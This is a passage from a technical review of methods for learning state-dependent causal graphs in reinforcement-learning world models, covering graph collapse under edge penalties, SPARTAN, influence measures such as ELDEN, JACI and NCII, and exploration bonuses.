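Reducing this loss lowers the sampled graph's probability, and lowers it more when f's error is larger. Over many samples, graphs that give smaller errors therefore become more probable relative to those that give larger ones. The weakness is that the total error, a single number, is the only feedback on 210 separate choices.

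### An accurate predictor with the wrong graph

The table gives the test losses, which measure the squared error of the predicted positions and velocities.

| Model | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Weighted version | 643.65 |
| Sampled version | 645.76 |
| f with the true graph | 397.22 |

The two versions did about equally well, and neither found the graph. The gradients for g fell to nearly zero early in training. With a penalty on edges, g usually ended up predicting an empty graph at every step, while without the penalty it tended to predict the full graph at every step.

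The predictions were still fairly good because this environment is easy to predict without a graph. Between collisions, a particle's velocity stays constant and its position barely changes, so copying the current state gives a low error. The large errors came from collisions that g had missed, where the predicted velocities could be badly wrong.

Luczkow described the improvement from the true graph as not significant, and concluded that extrapolating each particle's path works too well in this environment for training to improve g much. But the true graph lowered the loss by 38%, which suggests that a better g could have lowered it too. It is hard to say by how much, because the table doesn't show the spread between runs.

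Both versions also did better in training than a plain, fully connected model. Luczkow took this as a sign that g had at least learned that most connections are unnecessary, but the design of f could explain it equally well. Its message network is trained on up to 210 pairs of particles in every step, and what it learns from one pair applies to all the others, whatever graph g outputs.

### Why g stops learning

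A small calculation shows how the two networks can hold each other back. Suppose a collision changes a particle's velocity by c, and the weighted version predicts a change of pm, where p is the weight of the edge and m is the message. The squared error is (c − pm)², and its gradients are

∂/∂p = −2m(c − pm)

∂/∂m = −2p(c − pm).

The gradient for p has m as a factor, so g barely changes during training until f has learned to produce a useful message. The gradient for m has p as a factor, so f can't learn to do this if g has removed the edge. At p = m = 0 both gradients are zero, even though the prediction is completely wrong. With c = 1 and p = m = 0.01, the error is 0.9998 out of a possible 1, but both gradients are only about −0.02. If collisions occur in 2% of steps, averaging over all steps reduces the gradients to about −0.0004.

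The last layer of g makes the problem worse. It turns an unrestricted number z into a probability using the sigmoid function p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which has slope p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99, so g changes very slowly once it is close to an empty or a full graph. Luczkow trained the networks with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.1, 100 times the usual default. Steps that large could push g to one of these extremes within a few updates, so the training settings may be part of the cause, along with the environment.

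The sampled version has a different difficulty, because it rarely samples the true edges together. Suppose g gives every edge a probability of 0.1 and two particles collide. A sampled graph includes both of the edges between them only 1% of the time. If collisions occur in 2% of steps, a collision coincides with such a sample once in 5,000 steps. That sample also contains about 21 false edges, which makes it hard to separate their effects on the error from the benefit of the two true ones.

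### Error buffers and alternating training

Luczkow tried to strengthen the feedback by showing the networks more collisions. The program saved every state whose error was more than twice the recent average in a buffer. Once the buffer held 200 states, the program drew the next training state from it with probability 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and otherwise generated a new one. The loss rose sharply as soon as the program began to use the buffer, and it rose more at higher probabilities. Luczkow suggested that by then the networks were too close to a local optimum to escape. If the loss was measured on the training batches, some of the rise may reflect the larger share of hard states in them.

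To avoid the late start, Luczkow next filled a buffer using one model and then trained a fresh copy on it from the beginning. The results were better overall, but g still didn't learn, so the shortage of collisions was only part of the problem. A possible reason, based on the calculation above, is that more collisions make the average gradient larger but can't help much while p and m are both close to zero.

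The other idea was to train the networks in turn, so that g could learn before f learned to copy the current state. Luczkow trained g for 10, 15 or 30 batches at a time and f for between one and five, and removed the penalty on edges because it quickly led to an empty graph. The gradients for g still vanished, even when this method was combined with the prepared buffer. Training the networks in turn doesn't remove the dependence between them. While f is frozen and its messages are useless, no choice of edges improves the predictions, so g can't learn anything from extra batches.

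### When an edge pays for itself

The penalty on edges can cause a collapse in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both produce an empty graph. Take just two particles that collide in 2% of steps. A step costs an error of 1.0 if there is a collision and the model misses it, and 0.01 otherwise. Predicting a collision takes two edges, one in each direction. Let λ be the penalty per edge, so that the training objective is the average error plus λ times the average number of edges. (Edges from a particle to itself are free.)

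| Graph | Average error | Average edges | Objective at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always empty | 0.0298 | 0 | 0.0298 |
| Two edges during collisions only | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.014 |
| Two edges at every step | 0.01 | 2 | 0.21 |

The right graph has a lower objective than the empty one when 0.01 + 0.04λ is less than 0.0298, that is, when λ is below 0.495. As with the carts in the previous section, this limit doesn't depend on how often collisions happen, because in each collision the two edges lower the objective by 0.99 and add a penalty of 2λ. Above the limit, the empty graph has the lower objective, and the only remedy is a smaller λ.

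At λ = 0.1 the objective clearly favours the right graph, but training may not find it. At the start, g can't distinguish collisions from other steps, so it gives the edges roughly the same probability at all times. Raising that probability helps in 2% of steps but adds a penalty in every step. The choice is effectively between the last row of the table and the first, and the empty graph scores better unless λ is below 0.0099. For 15 particles with a collision in the same 2% of steps, any given pair collides much less often, and the limit drops below 0.0001.

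How well f predicts collisions also matters. If f has learned to remove only a tenth of the error in a collision, two perfectly timed edges reduce the error by 0.099 but add a penalty of 0.2. Gradient descent then removes the edges, f stops receiving the messages it was learning to use, and the model stays at the empty graph. In this case the optimisation causes the collapse, even though the objective ranks the graphs correctly.

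Starting with almost no penalty and increasing it later can avoid this. Wang and colleagues did so with the learned masks described earlier. Removing the penalty permanently doesn't work, because the right graph and the full graph then have the same error of 0.01 and nothing favours the smaller one. This fits with Luczkow finding full graphs without a penalty.

### Reading a graph from attention

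Pitis and colleagues used a transformer as the predictor, which avoided the need for a separate network for g. A transformer represents each component of the state as a vector, or token, and updates the tokens over several layers. In each layer, attention weights determine how much information each token receives from the others. These weights depend on the current state, so they are a natural source for a local graph.

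The weights of one layer aren't enough, since influence can travel through an intermediate token. If B takes information from A in the first layer, and C takes information from B in the second, then C depends on A without ever attending to it. Pitis and colleagues therefore multiply the attention matrices of all L layers:

M(s, a) = M₁(s, a) M₂(s, a) … M_L(s, a).

Rows stand for components at the current time step and columns for components at the next time step. The product is described as an upper bound on how strongly the network's outputs can respond to its inputs. A zero entry therefore means that the input does not influence the output. A positive entry shows only that a path connects the input to the output, and the network might not use the information that travels along it.

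Ordinary attention weights are never exactly zero, so turning them into a graph requires a threshold. Suppose that in each of two layers, cart 2's token puts 90% of its attention on itself and 10% on cart 1's token, while cart 1's token attends only to itself. Multiplying the two layers' attention matrices gives cart 1 a weight of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 in the prediction for cart 2. A threshold of 0.15 would keep the edge from cart 1 to cart 2, but 0.2 would remove it. Training doesn't determine which threshold is right, because the network learns only to predict the next state.

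Pitis and colleagues also tried a mixture of simpler networks with a penalty on dense masks, but the transformer did better in preliminary tests. In a simulation of four bouncing objects, they used the learned masks to recombine parts of different transitions into extra training data for an agent. This helped, but using true masks from the simulator helped more, by what Pitis and colleagues describe as a sizable gap. For two tasks in which a robot pushes or slides objects, they instead wrote a rule by hand that treats objects more than 10 cm apart as independent.

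The transformer in the bouncing-object task predicted next states poorly. An agent trained on its predictions did badly, but an agent that used only its masks did well. Luczkow's model predicted fairly well, but its graph was useless. A model's accuracy in predicting the next state, whether high or low, is thus weak evidence about the quality of its graph.

### Choosing from a codebook of graphs

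Hwang and colleagues, whose theorems the previous section described, restrict g to a limited list of graphs. An encoder network turns the current state and action into a vector, which the program replaces with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of K vectors. Another network turns that entry into edge probabilities, from which the program samples a graph for the predictor. All state-action pairs assigned to the same codebook entry form a region and share its edge probabilities.

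For the carts, two entries would be enough, one for when the carts are apart and one for contact. Suppose the entries are the numbers 0 and 1, and the encoder outputs 0.8 for carts at cells 4 and 5. The nearest entry is 1, so the model uses the contact graph. Changing the output to 0.81 would select the same entry, so the true gradient is zero. Training therefore passes the gradient for the chosen entry straight to the encoder, as if the replacement step weren't there. An extra loss keeps the encoder's outputs and the entries close together.

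The codebook helps with rare events. Once an entry covers only collisions, training balances the benefit of each edge in its graph against the penalty for including it only during collisions, however rare those are. Sharing a graph across a region also makes it harder for the model to fit a separate graph to a single noisy transition.

However, if the encoder's outputs all lie nearest to one codebook entry, the others receive no training and the model uses the same graph at every step. This collapse produces an environment-level graph rather than an empty one. It may be related to the instability that Hwang and colleagues saw with two groups in the chemistry environment. Having more entries than needed makes it less likely that one entry has to cover every step.

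The number of codebook entries needed can grow quickly with the number of objects. Fifteen particles have 105 pairs, so a codebook needs 106 entries to cover steps with at most one collision. Covering steps with two simultaneous collisions can take up to 5,460 more. A codebook suits environments with a few distinct modes, such as the chemistry environment with its two graphs. For the box of particles, attention is a better fit because it makes a separate choice for each pair and can apply the same rule to all of them.

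### SPARTAN

*SPARTAN: A Sparse Transformer World Model Attending to What Matters* (Lei et al., NeurIPS, December 2025) combines attention with a penalty on edges. Its main change to the transformer is to make each attention link either on or off. For each pair of tokens in each layer, the model computes a probability from the contents of both tokens and uses it to draw a 0 or a 1. A 0 blocks all information along that link, so no threshold is needed afterwards. During training, a smooth approximation to the draw lets gradients reach the probabilities.

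The model then works out which inputs can reach which outputs. If Aₗ is the matrix of links that are on in layer l, and I is the identity matrix, the path matrix is

Ā = (I + A₁)(I + A₂) … (I + A_L).

The identity is there because each token carries its own contents forward to the next layer. Suppose the first layer has a link from A to B and the second a link from B to C. Multiplying out gives Ā = I + A₁ + A₂ + A₁A₂, so the two links create edges from A to B, from B to C and, through the last term, from A to C. If the links came in the opposite order, A wouldn't reach C. SPARTAN penalises the path matrix rather than the individual links, so the penalty applies to indirect influence too.

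Lei and colleagues found that a fixed penalty was hard to set, and that too large a penalty left the model with no connections at all, as in Luczkow's experiments. They therefore replaced it with a constraint. SPARTAN minimises the expected number of edges on condition that the prediction error stays at or below a target τ, which is the error of a fully connected model. The training problem is

max over λ > 0, min over θ, of E[|Ā|] + λ(E[error] − τ),

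where θ stands for the parameters of the network. Here λ is a weight on the error instead of the edges, so the effective price of an edge is 1/λ. While the error is above the target, λ rises and edges become cheaper. Once the error falls below the target, λ falls and the model begins to remove edges. The price thus stays low until the model can predict well, which addresses the problem of a penalty that acts too early.

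In the example of two particles, a fully connected model has an average error of 0.01. With a target of τ = 0.01, the constraint rules out the empty graph, whose error is 0.0298, and the smallest graph that satisfies it has edges only during collisions. With τ = 0.015, however, the model could leave out the edges in a quarter of all collisions and still meet the constraint. The constraint also applies to the average error, so it does little to make the model include very rare interactions. If collisions occurred once in 1,000 steps, missing all of them would raise the error only from 0.01 to 0.011.

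### How close SPARTAN's graphs are to the truth

Lei and colleagues used two simulated environments and one set of real recordings. The first simulation is a version of Pong with a ball, two paddles and a score. The paddles follow the ball, so the ball affects both of them at every step, but a paddle affects the ball only when they collide. The second simulation, CREATE, has balls that bounce off a wall, climb a ladder or shoot out of a cannon. The recordings come from the Waymo Open Dataset of road traffic, and the task is to predict the path of one vehicle. A typical scene has about 50 vehicles and 800 lines from the map.

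The table shows the average structural Hamming distance (SHD) from the reference graphs for SPARTAN, a plain transformer, and a model that learns one graph for the whole environment.

| Model | Pong | CREATE | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 1.51 | 1.17 | 6.84 |
| Plain transformer | 6.37 | 6.29 | 10.6 |
| One graph for the environment | 5.42 | 8.77 | – |

The plain transformer's graphs were more than four times as far from the true graphs as SPARTAN's in both simulations, even though Lei and colleagues gave the transformer the attention threshold that best matched the true graphs. Yet the two models predicted about equally well, so prediction error alone would give little reason to prefer one model's graphs. The errors were 8.60 for SPARTAN and 8.83 for the transformer in Pong, 246.6 and 265.5 in CREATE, and 0.52 and 0.51 in traffic.

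SPARTAN's distance of 1.51 in Pong is less impressive than it looks in the comparison. In an ordinary step of Pong, the only edges between different objects are the two from the ball to the paddles. A model that left out every edge between objects would miss only those two, so its distance would be 2, which isn't much worse. The comparison is more favourable to SPARTAN if the distance also counts which objects are affected by the changes to the environment described below. The score for an empty graph would be an equally useful baseline in CREATE, where interactions start and stop.

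Lei and colleagues also tested whether the models relied on irrelevant objects. They removed every object that wasn't a parent of the one being predicted and measured the percentage change in prediction error.

| Model | Pong | CREATE | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 24.5% | 28.6% | 13.9% |
| Plain transformer | 1,140.2% | 138.2% | 32.8% |
| One graph for the environment | 22.2% | 73.6% | – |
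| Attention to nearest neighbours only | – | – | 25.5% |

This is stronger evidence that SPARTAN's graphs shape its predictions. In Pong, where the graph rarely changes, a single graph for the environment did slightly better than SPARTAN. In CREATE, where the graph depends more on the state, SPARTAN did clearly better. The traffic result shows the limits of distance-based rules, such as the 10 cm rule that Pitis and colleagues used. A car far ahead in the same lane can matter to a driver, while a nearby car in the opposite lane often doesn't.

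In some of the simulated training data, Lei and colleagues changed the rules of the environment, for instance by switching on gravity or making a paddle move away from the ball. An extra token indicates which change is in force, and edges from this token mark the objects whose behaviour has changed. The token serves the same purpose as the region label in the icy room example. To adapt to a new environment, SPARTAN keeps its network fixed and searches for the token that best fits a few observed sequences. With five sequences, it had lower errors than the other models. For changes included in its training data, it often did as well as if it had been given the correct token.

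### What SPARTAN still needs

SPARTAN starts with images, but it doesn't have to find the objects in them. In the simulations, Lei and colleagues supplied the true outline of each object, and a separate network compressed each object into a token. They suggest that searching for sparse local graphs might eventually help discover the objects too. Hwang and colleagues' method is given even more to start with, since its inputs are state variables rather than images.

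Lei and colleagues don't prove that SPARTAN finds the right graph when the number and type of objects vary between examples. The method can adapt only to changes that a token can describe. It adapted to combinations of familiar changes, but if balls began to teleport, there might be no suitable token, and retraining the network would work better. The reference graphs for traffic are human judgements about which vehicles matter, and Lei and colleagues call them subjective. Training is also slower, with the traffic model taking up to two weeks on four graphics processors, compared with less than one week for the transformer it was based on.

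*Using Sparse Transformers as World Models to Improve Generalization* (Ebersberger, 2025) applies the same combination of a transformer and a sparsity penalty to model-based reinforcement learning in environments whose components rarely interact. None of these results involves a physical robot that learns local graphs from its own experience.

### Checking a learned graph

A model can have a good average score even if it misses every interaction. In a box of 15 particles with one collision in 2% of steps, the empty graph has an average SHD of 0.04 and classifies 99.98% of the possible edges correctly, but it misses every collision. A model that found every collision but added one false edge every 20 steps would have a worse average SHD, 0.05. In typical control tasks, the extra dependencies appear in short bursts around contacts, so an average over all steps mostly measures performance between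 contacts. Graph scores and prediction errors are much more informative when reported separately for the steps with interactions, especially if the graph scores distinguish missing edges from false ones.

Luczkow's test with the true graph is also worth repeating elsewhere. If f predicts no better with the true graph than with the learned one, either the learned graph is good or f doesn't use graphs. Giving f an empty graph, or a graph from a different step, can distinguish these two explanations. If the error in collisions stays the same whichever graph f receives, the graph isn't contributing to the predictions.

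For the same reason, the object-removal test needs to be paired with a test of whether the model's predictions change when a true parent changes. A model that ignores all other objects would pass the removal test, since removing them wouldn't change its predictions. Suppose cart 2 is at cell 7 and the agent drives cart 1 forward. Moving cart 1 from cell 2 to cell 3 shouldn't affect the prediction for cart 2, but moving it from cell 5 to cell 6 should. The next section covers gradients and information measures, which allow similar comparisons on the learned model without changing the environment. However, they reproduce any mistakes in the model.

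Comparing several training runs can reveal edges that the data doesn't determine. When the carts are in contact, either cart's position can serve as a parent of cart 2's next position, so two runs may learn different edges and predict equally well. This disagreement is a reason not to read either graph as causal. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence in favor of a causal reading, because every run might collapse to the same empty graph.

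The most direct way to check whether one object influences another at a given time step is to change the first object in the simulator, keep the noise the same and run the step again. If the second object's next state changes, the first influences it at that step. Recorded traffic doesn't allow this check, because nobody can replay a real road with one car moved. A model trained on such recordings can match the human labels and predict accurately but be wrong about which cars a driver was responding to.

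## Detecting influence in single transitions and exploring to find it

To learn from its own experience what influences what, an agent needs a test that works on single transitions. It also needs transitions in which one thing influenced another, which random behaviour rarely produces.

### Why random actions seldom reveal an edge

Suppose cart 1 can also drive left, and the agent tosses a coin at each step to pick the direction. After n steps, cart 1 is typically about √n cells from where it started. If cart 2 is 100 cells away, driving straight to it takes about 100 steps, while reaching it by random moves takes on the order of 10,000.

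Random exploration does much worse in tasks where one wrong action undoes all progress. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) describes an environment where the agent must choose the same one of two actions about n times in a row to reach an informative state. A random policy gets there in roughly one episode in 2ⁿ, or one in a million for n = 20. Interactions between entities are also rare in more realistic simulations. *ELDEN* (Hu, Stone and colleagues, 2023) tests its method on household and kitchen tasks in which no more than 3% of the possible dependencies are active.

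Volodin and colleagues prove that a uniformly random policy explores enough if some graph fits the environment perfectly, because random actions will eventually reproduce whatever any other policy does. But they note that this may take too long in practice.

### Could have influenced, or did influence

When the carts stand at cells 4 and 5, the agent can move cart 2 by pushing, but cart 2 stays where it is if the agent does nothing.

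| Cells of the carts | Action | Could the agent have moved cart 2? | Did it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 7 | push | no | no |
| 4 and 5 | do nothing | yes | no |
| 4 and 5 | push | yes | yes |

Whether the agent could have moved cart 2 depends only on the state, but whether it did also depends on its action and on what happened next. An agent needs to know what it could influence when choosing where to experiment, and what it did influence when learning from a past success.

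An actual cause is an event that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion. Under the simplest criterion, the but-for test, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test blurs the distinction in the table. With the carts at 4 and 5, cart 2 would not have stayed put if the agent had pushed, so doing nothing counts as a cause of its staying. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about a robot arm that moves away from a nearby object. They conclude that the test can show only whether the agent has any influence in the current state, not which individual actions were causes. Their own measure therefore describes what the agent could do.

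### Measuring what an action could do

Seitzer and colleagues define the causal action influence on component j in state s as

C(s) = I(s'ⱼ; a | s) = E[KL(p(s'ⱼ | s, a) ‖ p(s'ⱼ | s))],

where E is the average over the actions that a policy π might choose. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero if they are the same. The formula compares the prediction for each action with the prediction for an unknown action.

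C(s) is the conditional mutual information from the section on environment-level graphs, computed for a single state instead of averaged over all states. If a coin toss chooses the action, C(s) is zero when the carts are apart and 1 bit when they are in contact. Its average over the starting positions is the 0.20 bits given earlier for the edge from a to y'.

C(s) depends on the policy π. A policy that pushes only on contact always takes the same action in a given state, so C(s) would be zero everywhere. Seitzer and colleagues prove that all policies that give every action a positive probability yield the same answer about whether the agent has influence, and they use a uniform policy.

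An agent in a continuous environment almost never visits the same state twice, so it can't directly compare the effects of different actions in that state. Instead, a neural network learns to predict a normal distribution for the next state. The program gives the network 64 random actions for the same state and scores influence by how far each prediction is from the average of all 64. The accuracy of the score therefore depends on the network, and Seitzer and colleagues found that networks sometimes fail to learn how actions affect objects.

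They tested the measure on a one-dimensional sliding task and a simulated robot arm that picks up an object. The table shows the best F1 score each method could reach. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Sliding task | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Causal action influence | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Contact sensor | 0.88 | 0.73 |
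| Uncertainty about the next state | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.62 |

The contact sensor probably did worse because the arm can influence an object before touching it, if it can reach the object within the step. The reference labels for the robot arm were themselves based on a rule of thumb about how far the arm can move in one step.

The measure covers only the direct effect of the agent's action within one step. It would miss cart 1's effect on cart 3 through cart 2 if that effect takes two steps. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the measure to the influence of one agent's action on another agent's next state.

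To test the influence of an object rather than the action, one can compare how well a model predicts the observed outcome with and without that object's state:

log p(s'ⱼ | s, a) − log p(s'ⱼ | s without sᵢ, a).

Causal Dynamics Learning used the average of this log ratio over all transitions as its score for whole environments, but the ratio can mislead in a single transition. If cart 2 is at cell 9 and stays there after a push, the ratio is 0.17 bits, although cart 1 was too far away to affect it. The fact that cart 2 stayed still is mild evidence about where cart 1 was, and the formula counts this as influence. If cart 2 is at cell 1, cart 1 can only be at cell 0, so hiding cart 1's position loses no information and the ratio is zero, even when cart 1 has just knocked cart 2 along the track.

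### Partial derivatives of a learned model

ELDEN, short for Exploration via Local Dependencies, tests whether a slight change in one component would change the prediction for another. It counts component i as an influence on component j if

|∂p(s'ⱼ | s, a)/∂sᵢ| ≥ ε.

The model may by accident have large derivatives with respect to irrelevant inputs, so training adds a penalty to the loss −log p(s'ⱼ | s, a), equal to λ times the sum of the absolute derivatives. In a simulated car-washing task, this penalty raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.54 to 0.78. Derivatives don't exist for discrete states, so Hu and colleagues blend pairs of real examples to create artificial ones between them.

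They compared the derivative test with the log ratio above, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC) and the best achievable F1.

| Environment | AUC, derivative | AUC, log ratio | F1, derivative | F1, log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thawing food | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Washing a car | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Kitchen robot | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The derivative ranks dependencies better overall, but the log ratio makes better yes-or-no decisions when its threshold is well chosen. These results support a weaker claim than Hu and colleagues' general one that ELDEN detects dependencies more accurately. ELDEN's clearer advantage is that it needs less computation, since the log ratio takes N times as much in an environment with N entities. Neither method is reliable in the kitchen environment.

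Looking only at slight changes can also miss influences. Suppose the carts move continuously, and a push throws cart 2 a fixed distance whenever cart 1 is within reach. Shifting cart 1 slightly then doesn't change how far cart 2 moves, so the derivative is zero even though cart 1 pushed it. The formula also misses influences if a model predicts a normal distribution of fixed width and the outcome falls exactly at its centre. The derivative of the density there is zero for every input, so the test, taken literally, would find no influences in a transition that the model predicted perfectly.

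### Actual causes and the Queen of England

The most commonly used definition of an actual cause, due to Joseph Halpern, refines the but-for test. The event X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if

- both events happened;
- Y would have been different for some other value of X, with some set of other variables held at their actual values;
- no smaller part of X meets these conditions.

Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) show in *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* that this definition counts too many things as causes. Suppose a pusher at position 49 moves two units to the right and pushes a block from 50 to 52, while an obstacle sits behind them at position 20. Under the definition, the obstacle's position is an actual cause of the block reaching 52, because the obstacle could have been in front of the block. Philosophers call this the Queen of England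 problem. If a flower bed withers because nobody waters it, the Queen counts as a cause, since she could have watered it.

To exclude such causes, Chuck and colleagues divide the states into regions. Each region has a set of relevant variables, and within the region, changing the other variables doesn't affect the outcome. A functional actual cause has to consist of the relevant variables for the region that contains the actual state. Of all the valid divisions, they choose the one with the lowest cost

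Σₖ (number of states in region k) × (number of relevant variables in region k).

If all states are equally likely, this amounts to minimising the expected number of edges in a local causal graph. Functional actual causes are therefore closely related to the parents in the local graphs from the previous sections.

In a small example, an object moves one cell forward unless an obstacle occupies that cell. An exhaustive search over 12 states identified the obstacle as a cause only in the two states where it blocks the object, for a cost of 2 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 14. Minimising the cost alone would instead list only the obstacle in those two states, because its position there determines the object's, and the cost would fall to 12. The same problem of stand-ins arose with the carts in contact. The search also used stricter versions of necessity and sufficiency, which presumably ruled that answer out.

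Exhaustive search is impossible in large environments, so Chuck and colleagues train two networks in turn, much as Luczkow did with g and f. One outputs a mask b = h(s) of relevant variables, and the other predicts the outcome y from the unmasked ones. The objective is to minimise

Σ (|h(s)| + β‖f(s, b) − y‖)

over the recorded transitions, where |h(s)| is the number of unmasked variables. The method is called JACI. The table gives its error rate in identifying causes, in percent, along with those of three other tests. "Random replacement" gives a variable random values and checks whether the model's prediction varies.

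| Environment | JACI | Derivative | Attention | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, one possible cause | 3.6 | 8.8 | 48 | 42 |
| Artificial, three possible causes | 4.5 | 41 | 47 | 44 |
| Pushing a block | 13 | 22 | 39 | 41 |
| Breakout, a bat-and-ball game | 3.6 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

JACI's lead is more convincing because the other tests used the best threshold for each environment. Random replacement repeats the Queen of England mistake, because some of the random values place a distant obstacle directly in the way. Without careful tuning, JACI can settle on a mask that includes everything or nothing, a weakness Luczkow also ran into.

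### Removing the suspected cause

A simpler way to rule out the distant obstacle is to imagine the scene without it. Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, assume that each component has a null state, in which it is absent. Component i interacts with component j in a transition if

p(s'ⱼ | s) ≠ p(s'ⱼ | s with i absent),

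where s'ⱼ is the outcome that occurred. In practice, they require the difference between the log probabilities to exceed a threshold.

In the cart example, this test shows whether cart 1 actually influenced cart 2. Suppose the carts are at cells 4 and 5 and a push sends cart 2 to cell 7. This outcome had probability 0.9 with cart 1 present and would have had probability 0 without it. If the agent does nothing, cart 2 stays at cell 5 with probability 1 either way, so there is no interaction. The test also avoids the errors of the log ratio because it removes cart 1 rather than treating its position as unknown. When cart 2 stays at cell 9 after a distant push, the model gives this outcome probability 1 whether or not cart 1 is there.

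The method, Null Counterfactual Interaction Inference (NCII), needs a model that predicts what happens when objects are missing. The model can learn this from recordings that contain different sets of objects. Without such recordings, Chuck and colleagues simulate absence using a model of how each object behaves by itself. Predictions for scenes unlike the training data may be wrong, and the test can count the error as an interaction. A second network is therefore trained to reproduce the test's results, and the program uses its output to retrain the prediction model.

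The table shows error rates in percent on test sets in which half the cases are interactions, so guessing would give 50.

| Environment | NCII | JACI | Derivative | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six colliding shapes | 7.4 | 30.6 | 24 | 18.4 |
| Air hockey | 11.3 | 16.9 | 47.5 | 39.8 |
| Robot pushing a block | 5.1 | 6.2 | 40.9 | 43.7 |
| Robot in a kitchen | 7.2 | 19.7 | 34.6 | 21.8 |

NCII was the most accurate in all four, though its lead over JACI on block pushing was small. The balanced test sets make all the methods look more reliable than they would be in practice. If interactions occur in 1% of steps and a method misclassifies 5% of each kind of step, it raises about five false alarms for every interaction it finds.

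Some components have no obvious null state. A cart can be removed, but it is unclear what removing a temperature or a floor would mean. The test also misses backup causes. If either of two bolts can hold a door shut alone, removing one changes nothing, so neither counts as a cause under the test. Halpern's definition handles this case by allowing the two bolts to be a cause together.

### Turning influence into a reward

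An agent can look for interactions deliberately if it receives a bonus for finding them. Seitzer and colleagues add the causal action influence to the task reward:

r(s) = r_task(s) + λC(s).

With no task reward, the simulated arm learned to grasp, lift and hold an object within 2,000 episodes. With both the task reward and the bonus, the arm reached a 60% success rate in picking and placing four times faster than without the bonus. Seitzer and colleagues also had the agent choose some exploratory actions by taking the one whose predicted outcome differed most from the average. This roughly doubled the speed of learning, and combining it with the bonus worked better still.

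This bonus rewards control, though, even after there is nothing left to discover. In the cart example, an agent would get 1 bit at every step that it kept the carts in contact, however well it already understood pushing. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cook a meatball. A robot rewarded for control would hold on to the pot with the meatball in it, because putting the pot on the stove means giving up control of both. One rewarded for prediction errors might instead keep rolling the meatball around the pot, since the motion is hard to predict.

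ELDEN instead rewards uncertainty about whether things interact. It trains several models that each produce a local graph, and rewards the agent with the variance of their outputs, averaged over all edges. If two of five models include an edge, its variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Once all five agree, the variance is zero and the agent has no more reason to repeat the experiment. The exploration bonus in Causal Dynamics Learning, described earlier, has a similar aim.

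In three of the four tasks that Hu and colleagues tried, only ELDEN learned to complete the task. These tasks require chains of interactions, such as turning on a stove that then heats a meatball. In the simpler thawing task, rewarding prediction errors worked faster. ELDEN's results also varied a lot. In some tasks, one of three training runs failed, and a badly chosen threshold ε could make learning fail completely. In the kitchen, the agent also succeeded when the log ratio replaced the derivative, which suggests that the reward scheme matters more than the particular test used to detect influence.

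A bonus based on disagreement between models can't guide the agent to a kind of interaction that none of them has encountered. If the training data contain no collisions, all five models may agree that the carts never interact, and the agent then gets no bonus for making them collide. It has to find the first collision by other means. The models then have to learn quickly from such rare events. In the kitchen environment, for example, ELDEN failed unless training gave extra weight to badly predicted transitions.

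Chuck and colleagues use their interaction test to select training data rather than to reward the agent. Hindsight relabelling, a standard technique, treats the outcome of a failed attempt as if it had been the goal. If a robot never touches a block, the relabelled attempt teaches it that leaving the block alone is a success. Their method keeps only attempts in which a chain of interactions leads from the agent's actions to the target object. Agents trained this way learned up to four times faster, and at least as fast as those using ELDEN's bonus or causal action influence. The method helps less in tasks such as walking, where interactions between objects matter less.

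### Experiments that remove false edges

Exploration can also remove false edges. If a rooster crows before every sunrise, a model may learn an edge from the crowing to the sunrise. Volodin and colleagues point out that moving somewhere without roosters would expose the mistake.

The hard-to-reach environment shows how data from a random policy can favour the wrong model. The agent receives a reward in two states, B and C. One feature signals both but fails with probability p. Another signals C perfectly but never signals B, which lies at the end of a long chain of identical actions. If p = 0.01 and the chain is 20 actions long, a random policy almost never reaches B. A model that relies on the C-only feature is then wrong in about one in a million episodes, while a model that relies on the noisy feature is wrong in one in a hundred, so fitting the data favours the C-only model. That model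 would be wrong in every episode if the agent always headed for B.

Volodin and colleagues therefore define the correct graph as the one that does best under the policy that is worst for it:

G* = argmin over G of max over π of L_π(G),

where L_π(G) is the squared prediction error on data collected by π. To approximate this, their method fits a sparse linear model, takes an edge with a positive weight, and rewards the agent for making the supposed cause as large as possible while the supposed effect is as small as possible. For the rooster, this means finding crowing without a sunrise. The new data goes into the next model, and the cycle repeats. In a grid world with keys, chests and a lamp, they report more accurate causal models than from random behaviour or from an agent pursuing the ordinary reward.

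If the agent finds crowing without a sunrise, the edge loses support. If it doesn't, the edge may be real, or the agent may not have learned how to reach such a state. The agent creates these conditions through its ordinary actions, so they are interventions only in the loose sense that Zhao and colleagues use.

### Does a robust agent have to learn a causal model?

All these methods assume that a causal model is worth finding. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions after a wide enough range of changes to that environment. The model can be recovered from the agent's behaviour.

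They consider an agent that makes one decision to maximise a known utility. An agent's regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible. The theorem has three main conditions:

- The decision does not affect the environment variables that determine the utility. A weather forecast meets this condition, but pushing a cart doesn't.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment, so that some changes call for a different decision.
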